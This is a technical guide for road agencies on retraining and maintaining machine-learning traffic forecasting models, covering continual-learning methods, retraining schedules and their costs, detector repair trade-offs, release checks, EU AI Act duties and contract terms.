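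Each night, the system trains on data from the last three to five weeks. It starts from the previous night's model and discards the hourly updates made during the day, so a crash on Tuesday afternoon can affect Wednesday's model only through one day of the training data. Samples from the same weekday as the coming day are used last, so that they have the most influence. A penalty also discourages forecasts that differ from those of the previous night's model.

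Lyu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, using Beijing trips from 29 September to 19 October 2024.

| Version | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Full system | 110.2 s |
| No hourly updates | 112.5 s |
| Nightly updates without replay | 113.6 s |
| Nightly updates without the penalty | 113.7 s |
| Full retraining every day, no continual learning | 114.7 s |
| Hourly updates only, each day continuing from the last | 118.6 s |

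Updating the model every hour, each time starting from the previous update, did worse than retraining it from scratch every day. The hourly updates probably accumulated the effects of temporary events, but this version also lacked the nightly training, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. The three-week test period also included China's National Day holiday, which favours a system that reacts quickly.

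DiDi then ran a live trial from 28 April to 11 May 2025, randomly assigning requests to DSETA or the existing system. DSETA's error was lower by 6.6% in Beijing, 2.4% in Xi'an and 0.7% in Wuhan. Most of Beijing's gain came during a six-day holiday, when the error was 12% lower, compared with 1.6% on other days. In Wuhan on ordinary days, the two systems' errors were nearly equal (121.71 and 121.74 seconds). The existing system used a different network, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the update method.

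Hourly updates therefore look worthwhile for a road agency mainly around holidays and other irregular days. DiDi also receives far more data than most agencies, with over 80 million completed trips in the Beijing dataset alone.

### Updating only the detectors that changed

CoMemNet, a method by Wu and colleagues, also reduces the training data, by updating the model on new detectors and those with the largest drift. It keeps a fast and a slow copy of the model. At each step, the slow copy's weights become a blend of 99% their old values and 1% the fast copy's. CoMemNet scores each existing detector by how far one copy's internal features would have to move to match the other's. It selects the top 3 to 5%, adds the new detectors and can also include their neighbours.

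Neighbours make up more of the training set than the headline 5% suggests. On one dataset in 2017, CoMemNet trained on 192 of the 871 detectors. Of these, 43 were the 5% of existing detectors, 21 were new, and the other 128, about two-thirds, were neighbours.

The table shows mean absolute errors over the next hour, in vehicles per five minutes, averaged over seven yearly periods.

| Training data for each update | PEMSD3 | PEMSD4 | PEMSD8 |
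|---|---|---|---|
| None after the first year | 35.8 | 35.3 | 34.8 |
| New detectors, without the drifted ones | 14.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| New and drifted detectors (CoMemNet) | 13.6 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
| All detectors | 13.0 | 21.6 | 15.8 |

Selecting detectors reduces accuracy by 2 to 8% compared with using them all. In a separate single run on PEMSD3, the selective version had a slightly lower error (13.7 against 13.9), so the difference there may be small. The first row exaggerates the general need for updates. Wu and colleagues also left a graph network unchanged after its first year, and its error on PEMSD3 was 17.8, only 10% above the 16.1 it had with yearly retraining.

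The elaborate drift score may not be necessary either. It was competitive with other ways of choosing detectors but not always the best. It also correlated at 0.64 with the change in a detector's average traffic, so an agency could start by ranking detectors on that change alone.

To measure forgetting, Wu and colleagues tested the final model on data from every earlier year. For each year, they subtracted the lowest error that any version since then had achieved on the same data, then averaged the results. A model whose error on 2011 data was 13 vehicles at its best and 37 after the last update would score 24 for that year. CoMemNet carries a compact summary of earlier periods into each update. The summary improved its current forecasts but increased its forgetting score from 20.7 to 24.0.

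That result matters less for traffic than it might elsewhere, because no agency needs to forecast 2011 traffic again. Agencies do need to forecast traffic for next Christmas, so a more useful test is to update a copy of the model through the summer and then score it on data from the previous winter.

### Adding detectors without relearning the road

New detectors cause a problem in graph networks because they change the links between old ones. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *More Sensors Only One Field*, measured this on a California dataset that grows from 480 to 1,698 detectors. A single expansion changed up to 72% of the links between nearest neighbours, but the correlation between detectors a given distance apart shifted by no more than 0.031 on average.

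Their method, STFO, therefore models traffic on a fixed grid of points instead of on the detectors themselves.

1. A shared network turns each detector's recent readings into a short list of numbers.
2. Each grid point takes a weighted average of these lists, with more weight for nearby detectors.
3. A second network works on the grid to represent how traffic spreads.
4. The forecast for a detector combines the values at nearby grid points with the detector's own recent readings.

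The averaging in step 2 keeps a new detector from distorting the grid. Suppose two detectors report 60 and 40 km/h and have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 at a grid point, which gives an average of 56 km/h. A new detector beside the first one also reports 60 km/h and has a weight of 0.8. The average becomes (48 + 8 + 48) ÷ 1.8 = 57.8 km/h. Without dividing by the total weight of 1.8, the result would be 104 km/h.

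Each period, the software fine-tunes the same set of weights, however many detectors there are. On a dataset that grows from 655 to 871 detectors, the largest version of STFO had an average error 8.4% lower than DOL, the strongest rival. On the larger dataset, its average error was 4.7% lower. In tests on air-quality stations, STFO forecast reasonably well at most new stations without any update, and fine-tuning then reduced errors at both new and old stations.

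STFO isn't completely independent of the layout, because the coordinates it assigns to detectors depend on which detectors exist. It also relies on a new detector measuring the same traffic as before. That holds when an agency fills a gap on an existing freeway, but not when the detector comes with a new road, which changes the traffic as well.

Results for such methods depend heavily on who runs the comparison. For EAC, an earlier continual-learning method, Chen and Liang report an error of 14.9 on the dataset with 655 to 871 detectors, while Wu and colleagues report 21.4. On PEMSD4, Wu and colleagues give EAC an error of 86, almost three times that of a graph network that had not been updated, which suggests a problem with the run rather than the method. An agency should test two or three candidates on its own data before relying on a published ranking.

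### Retraining from scratch

Full retraining fits all the weights again from a random start. This removes anything the old model learned from bad data, provided the new training data are clean, and leaves no chain of earlier updates to investigate if something goes wrong. Full retraining is not clearly more accurate, though. In tests by Wu and colleagues, CoMemNet's network did better when trained on all detectors than with selective updates, but even then it had a lower mean absolute error with selective updates than every other network they retrained from scratch.

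For many agencies, computing time is a weak argument against retraining, though it is the usual one. On PEMSD3, retraining a graph network for all seven periods took 180 seconds in total, compared with 104 for CoMemNet. The argument is stronger for a model covering thousands of detectors or a service that updates every hour.

Two models trained on the same data can differ because of their random starting weights. If five runs of the old version score between 19.6 and 20.4, a score of 19.8 from the new version is no evidence of improvement. A developer should therefore train each version several times.

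### Whether pretrained models remove the need for local training

Some forecasting models are pretrained on large collections of data from many fields. A developer can give one recent readings from a road that was not in its training data and get a forecast without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. If these forecasts were always good enough, agencies could stop retraining.

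*Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting* (2026) gives the best support for this idea. It tested Chronos-2 without local training on ten datasets, including highway flow, urban speeds and bicycle sharing. On most of them, the model was the most accurate or competitive. It often beat statistical baselines and networks built for the task, especially for forecasts further ahead.

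On San Diego weekends, however, Chronos-2 and TimesFM did worse than a historical average and much worse than locally trained networks. Average scores can hide such failures because weekdays outnumber weekends. They also hide the large errors that pretrained models made at the start of congestion in the Bay Area.

"Zero-shot" also means less than it seems to. The pretraining data listed in *Chronos-2* (2026) include Q-Traffic, a transport dataset with 45,148 series, so the model was trained on traffic data, though not necessarily from the buyer's roads. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) explains that these models extend to new series but not to new kinds of problem, and warns that information from the test data may leak into pretraining. An agency can rule out this leakage by testing only on readings recorded after the model's release.

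Local history helps pretrained models even without further training. *GAS-PFN* tested five pretrained models with 18 recent readings alone and again with a stretch of earlier local data added. For each model and dataset, it reports whichever version had the lower error on the test. A real user has to choose beforehand, so these scores slightly overstate the pretrained models' accuracy. Agencies should also give the pretrained and local models the same history when comparing them, because a network given only the last hour of data is at a disadvantage against a model given several weeks.

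The evidence justifies including a pretrained model in every comparison, but it doesn't support ending local retraining. A pretrained model is most useful on roads with too little history to train a local one, and as a substitute until an outdated local model is retrained. Faulty readings affect its forecasts too, and a new version from the supplier needs the same checks as a retrained local model.

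### Choosing the training window

Training a model on only recent data helps it adapt to changes in traffic, but the data may not cover every season. Suppose a bypass opened 30 days ago and cut a road's peak flow from 1,000 to 600 vehicles an hour. The average peak flow is 600 over the last 30 days but 967 over the last 365, so a model fitted to the full year would barely reflect the bypass. But if the bypass opened in July, a model trained only on the last 30 days would have no examples of school traffic.

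Giving recent data more weight seems an obvious compromise:

weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of 90 days, the latest 30 days of a year's data carry 22% of the total weight, up from 8% under equal weights. But the oldest 30 days, which come from the same time of year as the coming month, carry only 1.7%. An agency that uses this formula should restore full weight to last year's data for the coming season. DSETA's replay does something similar with weekdays.

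The best training window can also differ by road. Forecasts for detectors near the bypass might use only data collected since it opened, while forecasts for the rest use the full year. If one model forecasts all detectors together, the developer can exclude the outdated readings from the training targets without deleting the whole period. The developer can also multiply the old readings near the bypass by 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6. This keeps their seasonal pattern but assumes that the bypass took the same share of traffic at all times. The agency should check this assumption by hour.

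There is little published evidence on the best length. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on PEMS-BAY, the error rose from 1.63 to 1.70 mph (2.6 to 2.7 km/h) as the tuning data grew from one week to four. Another of their tables lists 1.70 mph for two weeks with the same network, so the trend may not be real. An agency can compare lengths by training on one month, three months and a full year of data, then scoring each model on the following weeks. It should repeat this from at least four starting dates, one in each season.

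### When a closure or a fault becomes normal

Fine-tuning on recent data fits a model to temporary changes in traffic as well as lasting ones. Suppose a lane closure cuts flow from 1,000 to 600 vehicles an hour for ten days, and the agency fine-tunes the model on those ten days and the four normal days before them. The average flow over the 14 days is 714. If a simple model now forecasts 714 instead of 1,000, its error during the closure falls from 400 to 114, so the update looks like a success. When the lane reopens and flow returns to 1,000, the updated model's error rises to 286, while the old model would have had no error.

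DSETA's nightly restart protects against events that last hours, but not against this closure. Ten days of closure in a five-week window still pull the average down to 886. The work-zone feed gives the closure dates, so the developer can mask those readings, or keep them and add the closure as an input.

A faulty detector does more lasting damage. If a loop misses 40% of vehicles, updating the model on its data builds in the undercount. In a graph network, the error can spread, because the fitted links now imply that 40% of the traffic leaves the road before that loop. Replay keeps the false readings in the training data even after the loop is repaired, unless someone removes them from the stored samples.

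Choosing detectors by drift makes this more likely. A loop that suddenly loses 40% of its count has changed more than almost any healthy one, so a method like CoMemNet could rank it near the top for updating. The selected detectors should therefore go through the checks that separate faults from traffic changes before training starts. Until the cause of a detector's change is known, the safest choice is to leave its data out of the update and use estimates from neighbouring detectors for its forecasts.

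### Checks before release

The developer first checks that closures, faults and filled values are masked in the data, and that readings from before a repair carry the right correction factor. The list of detectors in the new data must also match the model's list, identifier by identifier.

Next, the old and new models forecast the same fixed test set. This set should contain ordinary weeks from each season, holidays, days with crashes and the start of many queues, all from detectors known to be working. It has to stay out of training and the replay memory. Keeping the set fixed makes scores from different versions comparable, but the set also becomes outdated, so the agency needs a second test on the latest weeks. When a road changes permanently, its part of the fixed set needs replacing, or a model that has learned the new traffic will score worse than it should.

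The new model then runs beside the old one on live data, without affecting signals or published travel times. This exposes problems that don't appear in archived data, such as late readings. Two weeks may be too short to show a small improvement. Suppose the new model's daily error is 0.5 vehicles lower on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 1. After 14 days, the 95% range for the improvement is about −0.1 to 1.1, so the new model may be no better. If the model controls signals, it also has to pass the simulated failure test, because a trial in which it doesn't control them can't show how drivers would respond.

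Checking the results for each road can reverse a decision to release a new model. Suppose the new model lowers the error by 1 vehicle at 480 detectors and raises it by 15 at the other 20. The average error across all 500 falls by 0.36 vehicles, but if those 20 are on one corridor, its operators get much worse forecasts. The agency could keep the old model on that corridor and release the new one everywhere else.

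A model that updates automatically also needs automatic limits on its updates. DSETA keeps using the old weights until training has finished. It rejects an update that changes the weights by more than 10% overall, and it returns to the previous version and raises an alert if training takes longer than 15 minutes. These rules catch a training run that has gone badly wrong, but not one that damages only the weights for a single detector. If a model has a million weights of similar size and an update doubles the 32 that belong to one detector, the overall change is √(32 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 0.6%.

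To be able to return to an old model, an agency has to store its weights, input scaling, list of detectors and software version, and practise the switch before it is urgent. Any output corrections should go back to the values saved with the old model, because the current ones compensate for the new model's errors. If an agency updates the model nightly and keeps only the last seven versions, a loop detector that failed unnoticed ten days ago will have affected the training of all seven, so the agency should also keep a checked version from each month.

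## Setting a retraining schedule and budgeting for upkeep

Each model update costs money, mostly to pay the people who check the data and test the result, but an outdated model makes worse errors. An agency can update the model on fixed dates, when an alarm sounds, or around changes it knows about in advance, such as road works. It also has to divide its budget between the model and the detectors.

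### A formula for the interval

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls the cost of keeping an old model its staleness cost and weighs it against the cost of retraining. A simple version needs only two numbers. R is the cost of one update, and c is the amount by which the daily cost of error grows each day after it. Over T days, the growing errors cost cT² ÷ 2 in total, so the average cost per day is:

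cost per day = R ÷ T + cT ÷ 2

A longer interval spreads the price of the update over more days but leaves the model older on average. The cost is lowest where its slope, −R ÷ T² + c ÷ 2, is zero:

T = √(2R ÷ c)

If an update costs $2,000 and the daily cost of error grows by $10 a day, the cheapest interval is √400 = 20 days.

| Interval | Updating, per day | Error, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
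| 5 days | $400 | $25 | $425 |
| 10 days | $200 | $50 | $250 |
| 20 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 40 days | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 80 days | $25 | $400 | $425 |

Halving or doubling the best interval adds only 25% to the total, so rough estimates are good enough. Because of the square root, an agency that overestimates c by a factor of four sets an interval half as long as the best one.

The frozen-model test gives an estimate of c. In that test's invented example, the old model's error was 3.6 vehicles above the fresh model's after a year, so the gap grew by about 0.01 vehicles a day. Suppose a simulation shows that one extra vehicle of error across the network causes 40 hours of driver delay a day, which the agency values at $25 an hour. One vehicle of error then costs $1,000 a day, and c is about 0.01 × $1,000, or $10.

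Real models may age more slowly. Yin and colleagues measured five-year losses of 18.0% for STAEformer and 4.5% for STID. At the same prices, these losses give retraining intervals of 45 and 90 days respectively, if a fresh model's error is 20 vehicles and the loss builds up steadily.

An update can refit only part of the model. Refitting just the detector embeddings recovered 86% of the five-year accuracy gap for STAEformer, 88% for Graph WaveNet and 67% for STID. Partial refitting lowers R only slightly if most of the cost is checking and testing.

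### Where the formula fails

The formula works worst for sudden changes. Suppose a bypass opens five days after an update and raises the cost of error by $500 a day. Waiting 15 days for the next scheduled update costs $7,500, almost four times the price of an update. An early update is worthwhile if:

extra daily cost × days until the next scheduled update > R

At $500 a day, this is true whenever the next update is more than four days away. But on opening day the agency has no data on the new traffic pattern, so it may need to correct the model's output first and refit the model a week or two later.

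The formula also assumes that errors keep growing, but STAEformer's loss was about the same after ten years as after fifteen. If the daily cost of error grows by $10 a day for 15 days and then stays at $150, never updating costs $150 a day in the long run, which is less than any schedule would cost.

If training and testing take five days, the new model is already five days old when it enters service. This adds 5 × $10 = $50 to each day's cost but does not change the best retraining interval. A two-week trial beside the old model adds $140 a day, so long trials make more sense for a new design than for a routine update.

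An update may also waste money if the agency will soon replace the model. One update halfway through the remaining H days saves cH² ÷ 4, so with these figures it pays for itself only if more than 28 days remain. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general upper limit on the number of worthwhile updates. With the same figures, this limit rules out updating when 15 days or fewer remain, but it allows up to 350 updates over a year, so it is too loose to set a schedule.

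### Fixed schedules compared with alarms

Most studies of retraining frequency use data from fields other than traffic. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared fixed schedules with two kinds of alarm in 3,933 runs, none on traffic data. One alarm sounded when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN, the adaptive-window test. Each policy that retrained the model could do so at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the main experiment, an artificial data stream of 10,000 steps changed halfway through, and a retrained model took between 11 and 520 steps to enter service. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the change, for models that were not updated between retrainings.

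| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The fixed schedule clearly did better after sudden and gradual changes. The threshold alarm's lead under recurring change could be due to chance.

The alarms did badly mainly because they retrained at the wrong times. With the shortest delay, the threshold alarm triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. ADWIN missed most gradual changes. With the longest delay, the system couldn't start another retraining for 520 steps, which kept the threshold alarm from using up its budget too early. Its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly above the fixed schedule's average. An agency can get the same benefit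 by setting a minimum gap between alarm-triggered retrainings and keeping some of the year's budget in reserve.

Delay can disrupt a fixed schedule too. When retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520, the system skipped every other update. An agency that plans monthly updates but needs five weeks to approve each one will have the same problem.

Dasari also tested simple linear models that learned a little from every new observation and received the correct answer immediately. For these, no retraining policy did noticeably better than never retraining. Traffic forecasts can be scored within about an hour, so frequent output corrections might similarly reduce the need for retraining, but this experiment can't establish that for neural networks.

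Alarm-triggered retraining did better in *Prepared for the Unknown*, which used data on computer capacity. It required half as many retrainings as a monthly schedule and lowered the error for half of the series, so it saved work without clearly improving accuracy. For one machine, the monthly schedule was usually much more accurate. In classification tasks, Regol and colleagues found that alarm-based methods work well when retraining is cheap but retrain far too often when it is expensive.

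Retail studies suggest that frequent retraining often does little to improve forecasts. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten models on more than 43,000 series of product sales, with schedules ranging from weekly retraining to none for a year. For most models, the error rose by less than 5% even without retraining. In the daily data, forecast ranges worsened more than single forecasts. Zanotti attributes the small losses to stable demand, so the result offers little evidence about a road network after a bypass opens.

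*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) adds that retraining less often can keep successive forecasts consistent, and cites computing savings of up to 75%. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) distinguishes refitting a model from searching for a better design, and describes earlier tests on business and retail data in which searching less often gave similar or better accuracy. A traffic agency could likewise refit its model every month or two and reconsider the design once a year.

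One study that did use traffic data supports infrequent retraining in ordinary conditions. *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026) covers a year of travel times on 5,000 road segments in Seoul. Its model chose routes using only data from the preceding week. On long routes, drivers would have lost an average of 1.23 minutes compared with the best route in hindsight. In the worst cases, the losses were close to those of a method using data only ten minutes old. The model estimated its map of traffic patterns once, at the start, and urban development could make that map outdated, according to the paper.

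A sensible plan is therefore a fixed schedule based on the formula, with early updates when someone investigates an alarm and confirms a lasting change in traffic. Dasari leaves tests of such combinations to future work.

### Updates around known changes

Road works and major events are scheduled, so an agency can prepare for them without waiting for an alarm. Before the works begin, it saves the ordinary model and decides whether to add the closure as an input, use a temporary model or switch to a simpler forecast. When the works end, it restores the ordinary model and checks it against the first week of readings.

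The new traffic pattern doesn't exist yet. Planners can simulate it, but simulating many combinations of closures takes a lot of computing. *Machine Learning Predictions for Traffic Equilibria in Road Renovation Scheduling* (2025) trained models to predict the simulated congestion directly. The best one had an average error of 11%. This error is relative to the simulator's results, so errors on real roads could be larger.

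The Los Angeles 2028 Olympics will create a planned change of this kind. Caltrans' *Project Report* (2026) describes a network of lanes reserved for athletes, officials and event buses. It forecasts an average morning-peak flow of 7,923 vehicles an hour in the general-purpose lanes of Interstate 405 during the Games, 15% more than the 6,869 expected without them. The carpool lanes will become Games lanes, and their flow is forecast to fall from 1,280 vehicles to the equivalent of 229 cars.

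Caltrans expects traffic to return to its usual pattern after the Games. An agency that retrained its only model on Games traffic would then have to undo the update. Installing and removing the temporary signs and markings can disrupt traffic before and after the Games, so both need their own entries in the calendar.

### What upkeep costs

In 2007, Rajagopal and Varaiya put the cost of replacing Caltrans' loop system in California at $320 million. The state-owned communication equipment had cost another $325 million, and running the network cost $19 million a year. With 25,000 sensors, that is $12,800 to replace each one and $760 a year to connect it. These are historical averages that include shared equipment as well as the loops.

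Caltrans' *‘Signals, Signs and Sensors’ High on Fix-It List* gives equipment lifetimes of 10 to 25 years. Replacing the 2007 system over that time would have cost $13 million to $32 million a year, before repairs. Annual funding for all the state's traffic equipment rose from $85 million in 2015 to $216 million by 2019. Crews and contractors made more than 80,000 checks and repairs a year, and over 30% of the equipment was still past its expected life.

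| Cost | Published figure | How to estimate it locally |
|---|---|---|
| Detector repair and replacement | $12,800 per sensor to replace (2007) | Recent repair contracts, including failed visits |
| Lane closures | $2.5 million for traffic control across the Games project (2026) | Crew, signs and driver delay for each closure |
| Communications | $760 per sensor a year (2007); $3 million for fibre and $2 million for satellite backup in the Games project (2026) | Line rental, power, modems and repairs |
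| Cameras | $150,000 each, on a 40-foot (12 m) pole (2026) | Supplier quotes, plus cleaning and counting software |
| Purchased probe data | – | Supplier quotes for the same roads and reporting delay |
| Data cleaning and engineers | – | Hours spent on each update and each alarm |
| Computing | – | Training time × hourly price, plus storage |

The camera price excludes several project costs, including the 10% Caltrans adds for moving crews and equipment to the site and the 15% it adds for contingencies. The traffic-control figure covers the whole project, so it doesn't give the price of closing one lane for a night.

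Caltrans found purchased data useful for travel times in remote areas, where wired detectors cost too much, but not for lane-by-lane volumes or vehicle types. An agency that buys probe data to save money should therefore keep enough detectors to check it.

In Britain, the trade association ITS UK is campaigning for a public fund to replace obsolete signal equipment. ITS UK's *Stuck on Red* (2026) argues that the fund would pay for itself within a few years through lower operating costs. It gives no prices to support that estimate, and the campaign's backers include companies that sell the equipment.

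The $245.9 million Games project will install 256 cameras, electronic signs and temporary lanes. Its statement of need lists "detection devices" among the equipment to improve, but both of its cost estimates list $0 for loop detectors and traffic monitoring stations. Los Angeles and Ventura, where most loops were out of service in June 2025, will therefore get many more cameras but no specific budget for loops from this project, though other projects may still pay for loop repairs. The new cameras could count vehicles if Caltrans added suitable software, but their counts would need the same checks by day, at night and in rain as any others.

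### Which costs coding agents reduce

AI coding agents can cut the cost of the office work by writing screening rules, matching detector lists between years, comparing the configuration table with construction plans, running hundreds of simulated failures and preparing test reports. People still have to close lanes, replace stolen cable, cut new loops into the road, and either count vehicles on site or check a sample of video.

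Suppose the $2,000 update consists of 19 hours of staff time at $100 an hour and $100 of computing. If agents reduce the staff time to five hours, the update costs $600. The best interval falls from 20 days to 11, and the total cost falls from $200 to $110 a day. Updating almost twice as often creates more chances to train on data from a faulty detector, so staff should spend most of their five hours reviewing the data and the test results.

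Field costs barely change, so as office work gets cheaper, detectors and communications take up a larger share of the budget. An agency may then be tempted to keep updating the model because that is the cheapest option.

### One more repair or one more update

In an illustrative example, a network has 500 detectors, and one extra vehicle of error at each detector costs $2 a day, or $1,000 across the network. The agency can either update the model after 20 days or repair a loop that has been dead for months. Forecasts for that loop's road now rely on estimates from neighbouring detectors.

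| | Model update | Loop repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Reduction in error | 0.2 vehicles at each of 500 detectors | 25 vehicles at the loop and 2 at each of four neighbours |
| How long it lasts | 20 days | 300 days |
| Chance that it works | 100% | 60% |
| Expected reduction × days | 2,000 | 5,940 |
| Value at $2 | $4,000 | $11,880 |
| Value per dollar spent | $2.00 | $1.98 |

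The update and the repair are almost equally worthwhile, but small changes in the situation could make one clearly better. After a bypass opens, an update might reduce the error by 2 vehicles instead of 0.2 and return $20 per dollar. If the loop had never worked, the chance of a successful repair might be only 9%, roughly the share that California's crews claimed to have fixed, and the repair would return 30 cents per dollar. Sending a crew to a loop that would recover by itself in ten days would be an even worse choice.

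A model's usual error score doesn't measure the benefit of repairing a dead detector. Masking excludes that detector from the score, so the large forecast errors on its road don't count. Once the detector works again, forecasts for that road are scored and may even raise the average error. To estimate the benefit, the agency has to hide the data from a similar working detector and measure how much worse the forecasts get.

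At a traffic signal, delay is a better measure. In the earlier example of a signal on maximum recall, one faulty detector raised the average wait from 7.7 to 11.1 seconds. If 20,000 drivers use the junction each day, the fault adds about 19 hours of delay a day, which costs $472 at $25 an hour. A $6,000 repair therefore pays for itself in 13 days. Updating a forecasting model would not reduce this delay.

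If an agency can afford both the repair and the update, the repair should usually come first. If it updates the model first, it pays to train the model on faulty or estimated readings and may have to retrain it after the repair.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and is in force.

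Under the amended definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The table applies this definition to common traffic systems, but a lawyer would have to confirm each case.

| System | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion forecasts and travel-time signs | Outside the high-risk rules | Errors mainly cause delay |
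| Gap filling in a planning archive | Outside | It doesn't control traffic |
| Fixed rules written entirely by people | Outside the Act | They are not AI |
| Learned signal timing, with a separate controller enforcing safe intervals | Uncertain, probably outside | The controller prevents conflicting greens |
| Detection of wrong-way drivers, or speed limits set to prevent crashes | Probably high-risk | The purpose is safety |

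Whether the high-risk rules apply depends more on a model's purpose than on its type. The same forecasting network could fall outside them when it predicts travel times but be covered when it triggers a warning about a queue around a bend.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires training and test data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must monitor its performance after release. The agency using the system must also monitor it and make sure any input data the agency controls are suitable. The agency therefore still has to check its own detectors, even if a supplier has promised to maintain the model.

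Retraining that substantially modifies a system requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the rules. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A provider that expects to retrain monthly should therefore document the permitted data, the method, the limits on changes and the release tests from the start. An agency that substantially modifies a purchased system can take on the provider's duties.

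The detailed guidance is unfinished. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, had appeared. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the text of the Act, so it is convenient for checking the current wording, including the transitional rules for systems already in use.

Separate rules for traffic data can apply even when no AI is involved. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670, which has applied since January 2025, covers data for real-time traffic information, including closures, road works, speeds and volumes. Organisations that hold such data must keep them up to date and share them in standard formats through national access points, with information about their quality. The regulation governs the exchange of existing data, so it doesn't require an agency to install a detector on every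 road. Complying with it also doesn't show that a forecasting model is accurate.

### Contract terms

When a forecast is wrong, the model's supplier and the contractor who maintains the detectors can each blame the other. A contract can settle many of these disputes by requiring two error scores, one for detectors that passed every check and one for a test with a fixed share of detectors switched off. The supplier is responsible for both scores, and the contractor is responsible for keeping the share of failed detectors below the share switched off in the test.

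| Subject | Suggested term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The agency owns the original readings, arrival times and fault flags | Nobody can reconstruct what the model received |
| Completeness | At least 95% each month on every named corridor | A network average of 95% can hide 25 dead detectors out of 500 |
| Accuracy of readings | An independent video count at agreed sites each year | A steady undercount passes every automatic check |
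| Probe data | 60 days' notice of a change in source, with both feeds running for several weeks | A new source looks like a change in traffic |
| Monitoring | A monthly comparison of old and fresh models, by road and hour | The average hides a failing corridor |
| Retraining | Agreed dates, reasons for early updates, and a named person who approves each release | The model learns from a closure or a broken loop |
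| Failure | A tested fallback and a time limit for restoring the previous version | Drivers wait while companies argue |
| Legal duties | Named provider and user under the AI Act, with planned changes documented | A routine update triggers an unexpected assessment |
| End of contract | The agency receives the weights, input scaling, detector list, software and test results | A new supplier has to start again |

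The percentages and deadlines are starting points for negotiation. The completeness term needs exceptions for planned closures and power cuts outside the contractor's control. The contract should also specify who decides whether an exception applies.

Paying the supplier for each update encourages unnecessary updates, while a flat fee encourages too few. A flat fee for an agreed schedule, with a fixed price for justified early updates, reduces both problems. If the contract includes a bonus for accuracy, the agency should calculate the score itself on test data the supplier hasn't seen. Otherwise the supplier could earn the bonus by leaving out the hours after crashes, when forecasts are usually worst.
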